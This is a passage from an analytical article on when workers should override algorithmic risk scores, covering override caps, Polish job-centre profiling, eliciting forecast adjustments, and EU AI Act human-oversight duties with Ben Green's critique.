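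Paperwork can also push decisions in one direction. In Allegheny County, closing a report with a very high score requires a formal override, while investigating a low-scoring one usually doesn't. This difference makes sense if missing maltreatment is the worse error, but it has the same effect as lowering the threshold for investigating.

A cap would probably have done little to improve the bail decisions, because skilled and unskilled judges overrode at similar rates. Basing each judge's authority to override on their past record looks more promising, since judges' skill was fairly stable over time. But skill is hard to measure. Someone who is right in half of her overrides in the long run still has about a one in six chance of being right, by luck, in at least 58% of a sample of 50. Many outcomes are also missing, and Babichenko's proof suggests that grading staff on their overrides could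 distort their decisions.

An organisation could instead vary authority by type of case. It would group cases that the model scores alike, test whether workers' judgments predict outcomes within each group, and allow more discretion where they do. This pools the records of all workers, so it needs less data on each one.

### How to spend a limited number of overrides

A worker with a cap on overrides has to decide which cases to use them on. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, analyse this as a problem of saving. In their analysis, each day two households need a single place in a housing programme. The default gives it to the needier household, but the worker can override this to give it to the household that would benefit more. Sometimes the needier household would also benefit more, so an override would gain nothing.

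The worker has k overrides left. She should use one today if

gain today ≥ V(k) − V(k − 1)

where V is the total welfare she can expect over the remaining days with that many overrides. The right-hand side is the value of saving an override for later.

Suppose she has one override and two days left, and that an override would gain nothing on half of all days. The table gives invented gains for the other half.

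| | Possible gains | Value of saving the override for the last day | What to do on the first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar gains | 4 or 6, equally likely | 2.5 | Use it for either |
| Rare large gains | 1 (90% of the time) or 41 (10%) | 2.5 | Use it only for 41 |

The average gain is the same in both rows, but rare large gains make it worth waiting. Multiplying every gain by ten would also multiply the value of saving by ten, so she would make the same choices. Pokharel and colleagues prove this for a broad class of distributions. An ideal worker's override rate therefore depends on how unequal the gains are, so a manager can't infer from a low rate that overrides do little good.

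Broken-leg cases are rare and valuable, so a worker with a monthly cap should mostly save her overrides for them. On the last day of the month, she should use any she has left, however small the gain. This would do no harm if she judged every gain correctly, but real workers often misjudge exceptions, so the cap could encourage poor overrides at the end of each month. Letting staff carry unused overrides forward would weaken that incentive. A strict cap also seems indefensible at a child-abuse hotline, where a screener who had reached her limit might have to close a report after hearing about serious injuries.

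Pokharel and colleagues compared their model with records from homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers placed households in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. They had no scoring tool and no formal limit on their discretion. The researchers trained a simple decision tree to predict placements from 34 household characteristics, and counted any placement that differed from its prediction as an override.

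Caseworkers' departures from the tree's predictions varied with the places available. When about four more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that a caseworker would choose shelter against the tree's prediction were 19% lower. When about six more than usual had left shelters, those odds were 16% higher. Caseworkers also departed from the predictions in all kinds of ways more often on Mondays, possibly because they spent a weekly budget early or faced a backlog of difficult weekend cases.

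This is reasonable evidence that scarcity affects discretion, as many other theories would predict, but not that a cap improves decisions. Nobody imposed a cap, and the analysis doesn't measure whether the departures helped the households.

### Why Polish clerks rarely changed a profile

Staff may rarely override recommendations even without a cap. In 2014, Poland's job centres began using software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, based on 24 questions. About one in three people got the third profile, which excluded them from most forms of help. Clerks could change the result, but *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018) reports that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. Almost half of the clerks had changed a profile at least once.

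A clerk who changed a profile had to type a justification, and an on-screen warning reminded her that the system recorded all such changes. Clerks had an average of 234 unemployed people each in 2014, and most profiling interviews in 2015 took four minutes or less. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that staff feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change. A clerk could be blamed for a wrong override, but the unemployed person bore the consequences of a wrong profile and had no right of appeal.

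Despite the low override rate, 80% of local job centres told a government evaluation that the system should change, and 44% said profiling was useless in their daily work, according to AlgorithmWatch.

Some clerks used their discretion before the software produced a result. The software offered 22 possible obstacles to finding work, but homelessness wasn't among them. For a homeless person, one clerk might select "too much competition", while another made sure the person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. The log would contain no override in the first case, and the ministry would get false data about competition instead of learning that its list was incomplete.

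In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022), the same researchers conclude that clerks' reluctance depended on policy and working conditions as well as on these hidden workarounds. *How Context Matters*, a later article on the Polish system, adds professional norms and the technology itself. Neither finding shows that more overrides would have produced better profiles. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament should have specified the data the tool used, and the government then decided to abolish the tool.

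### What to record

A useful log would record the outside fact, how the worker learned it, whether she knew it before seeing the score, and how much it changed her estimate. It should also save the score, the inputs and the model version. Otherwise nobody can later tell whether the model already had the fact.

Organisations could ask workers to give a short reason in a random sample of the cases where they follow the recommendation. This would make overriding less of a burden by comparison. It would also record outside facts that support the recommendation, which ordinary logs omit. The organisation could then respond differently to each kind of fact.

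| What the records show | Possible response |
|---|---|
| A common fact that predicts outcomes among cases with the same score | Add it to the model |
| A common fact that doesn't predict outcomes | Train workers not to override because of it |
| A fact too rare to test | Leave it to workers, but ask them to verify it |
| A wrong input | Correct the record and run the score again |

Missing outcomes remain a problem. For close decisions with no sign of immediate danger, an organisation could address this by using a lottery to decide which requested overrides go ahead, then comparing outcomes between the two groups. It would need about 290 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in bad outcomes from 30% to 20%.

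### Asking only for the adjustment

An organisation can also obtain information the model lacks without letting the worker make the whole decision. People are usually asked for their own forecast. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, compare this with asking people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast to account for information that they have and it doesn't use. In both cases, the algorithm uses the answer as an input and makes the final prediction.

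Suppose an algorithm forecasts how long an operation will take. It handles the recorded facts correctly, but its typical error is 20 minutes because it lacks some facts that the surgeon knows. The surgeon's typical error is 10 minutes when she judges the effect of those missing facts and 20 minutes when she judges the effect of the recorded ones. If the algorithm gives her answer the best possible weight, the results are as follows.

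| What the surgeon provides | Typical error of the final forecast |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 minutes |
| Her own forecast of the whole duration | 15 minutes |
| An adjustment for the missing facts | 9 minutes |

A person's own forecast includes their errors in using both the algorithm's information and their own, while their adjustment to the algorithm's forecast includes only the errors in using their own. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong prove that asking for the adjustment gives more accurate predictions when people make random errors, and that asking for either works equally well when the forecaster is perfectly consistent. The advantage of asking for the adjustment grows with people's errors in using the algorithm's information and shrinks with their errors in using their own. Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

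The method may also discourage a habit that Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong describe in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*. They hypothesise that people average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they have information it lacks. Someone who does this will change the forecast even when she has nothing to add. Asking her how much to adjust for missing information should make it clear that no adjustment is needed.

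But workers can answer well only if they know what information the algorithm uses, and many Allegheny hotline staff didn't. The organisation also needs outcomes to learn how much weight to give the adjustments. Outcomes arrive quickly in operations but slowly, if at all, in child protection. The case for the method is therefore stronger in forecasting than at a hotline. Students and online workers are also only a rough guide to how professionals would respond.

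### Moving outside information into the model

When workers keep making the same adjustment for the same reason, the organisation can add that reason to the model. This worked for the supermarket software that learned to account for shelf-filling. It worked less well in Allegheny County, where the allegation categories added in 2018 left out the details that mattered to screeners.

Language models could use more of this detail, because they can read case notes or a transcript of the call. A transcript might show the difference between a quarrel over homework and a frightening threat, even if the screener would put both in the same category. Notes and transcripts still wouldn't include the answer to a question nobody asked, or something a doctor noticed about a patient but didn't mention.

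Letting the model read notes also makes the score less independent of the worker. If a screener writes that a caller sounded credible and the score rises, she may take the higher score as confirmation of her impression. She could also change the score through her choice of words, which would be harder to detect than a wrong category. Developers would have to exclude anything written after the decision, since notes from an investigation could reveal that a screener had already been worried. If callers describe Black and white families differently, a model that reads the callers' words may learn the difference.

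Screeners who have learned to adjust for the caller's account because the score ignores it would also need to stop once the model reads the transcript, or they will count the account twice. The Colorado county avoided this by keeping the allegation out of its model. A model that reads everything may be more accurate on its own but make it harder for workers to tell what is still missing.

An organisation could test this before changing anything for staff by running the new model in the background and repeating the swap test on cases the new model scores alike. If workers' decisions still predict outcomes, the workers probably know something that isn't in the text. If the decisions no longer predict outcomes, the organisation has less reason to allow overrides based on the call.

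### Does a legal duty of human oversight help?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

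These duties don't apply yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a 2026 amendment postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, which include hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. The amendment didn't change what the duties require. High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, have until August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that they mainly gave the EU more time.

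Ben Green, the best-known critic of such duties, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that all 41 depend on people being able to judge algorithmic advice, which they mostly cannot do, since research shows that they often follow bad advice and override good advice.

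The duty can then do harm by making a flawed tool seem safe. Green points out that Allegheny County defended the AFST partly by citing its workers' willingness to use their discretion. The duty can also shift blame to frontline staff. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although the department's leaders had chosen to use an unreliable system.

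Green also criticises guidance that treats a decision as fully automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often. Poland's override rate of 0.58% would fail that test, and staff there probably were rubber-stamping. But a good model with few real exceptions would also have a low override rate, and requiring its staff to meet a minimum rate would mostly add mistaken overrides.

Green argues that if officials don't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it, and that if it ignores an essential factor, they should add that factor. He would require agencies to justify a tool in writing, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval before using it.

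Defenders of human oversight can reply that much of the evidence against it comes from experiments in which people had no outside information. Green himself acknowledges that Allegheny staff caught many wrong scores. Some essential facts also can't be added to a model because nobody records them. Abandoning the tool would leave people to decide without it, which seems to have been worse for children in Colorado.

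A less ambitious reply is that badly designed oversight can improve, and Green accepts that some improvement is likely. He suggests that researchers evaluate training, written reasons and supervisors' approval, and says it can help to ask people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's advice. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that the law should require continuous testing of whether human control works. The EU's data protection supervisor has published a checklist for this purpose, according to DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making*.

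This narrows the disagreement, because both sides can accept a duty to show that oversight improves decisions. Article 14 requires that people be able to override a system, as the Polish clerks were, but it doesn't explicitly require evidence that their overrides help. The Colorado trial comes much closer to the evidence Green wants, although his proposal would also have required the county to publish its case for the tool and win public approval first.
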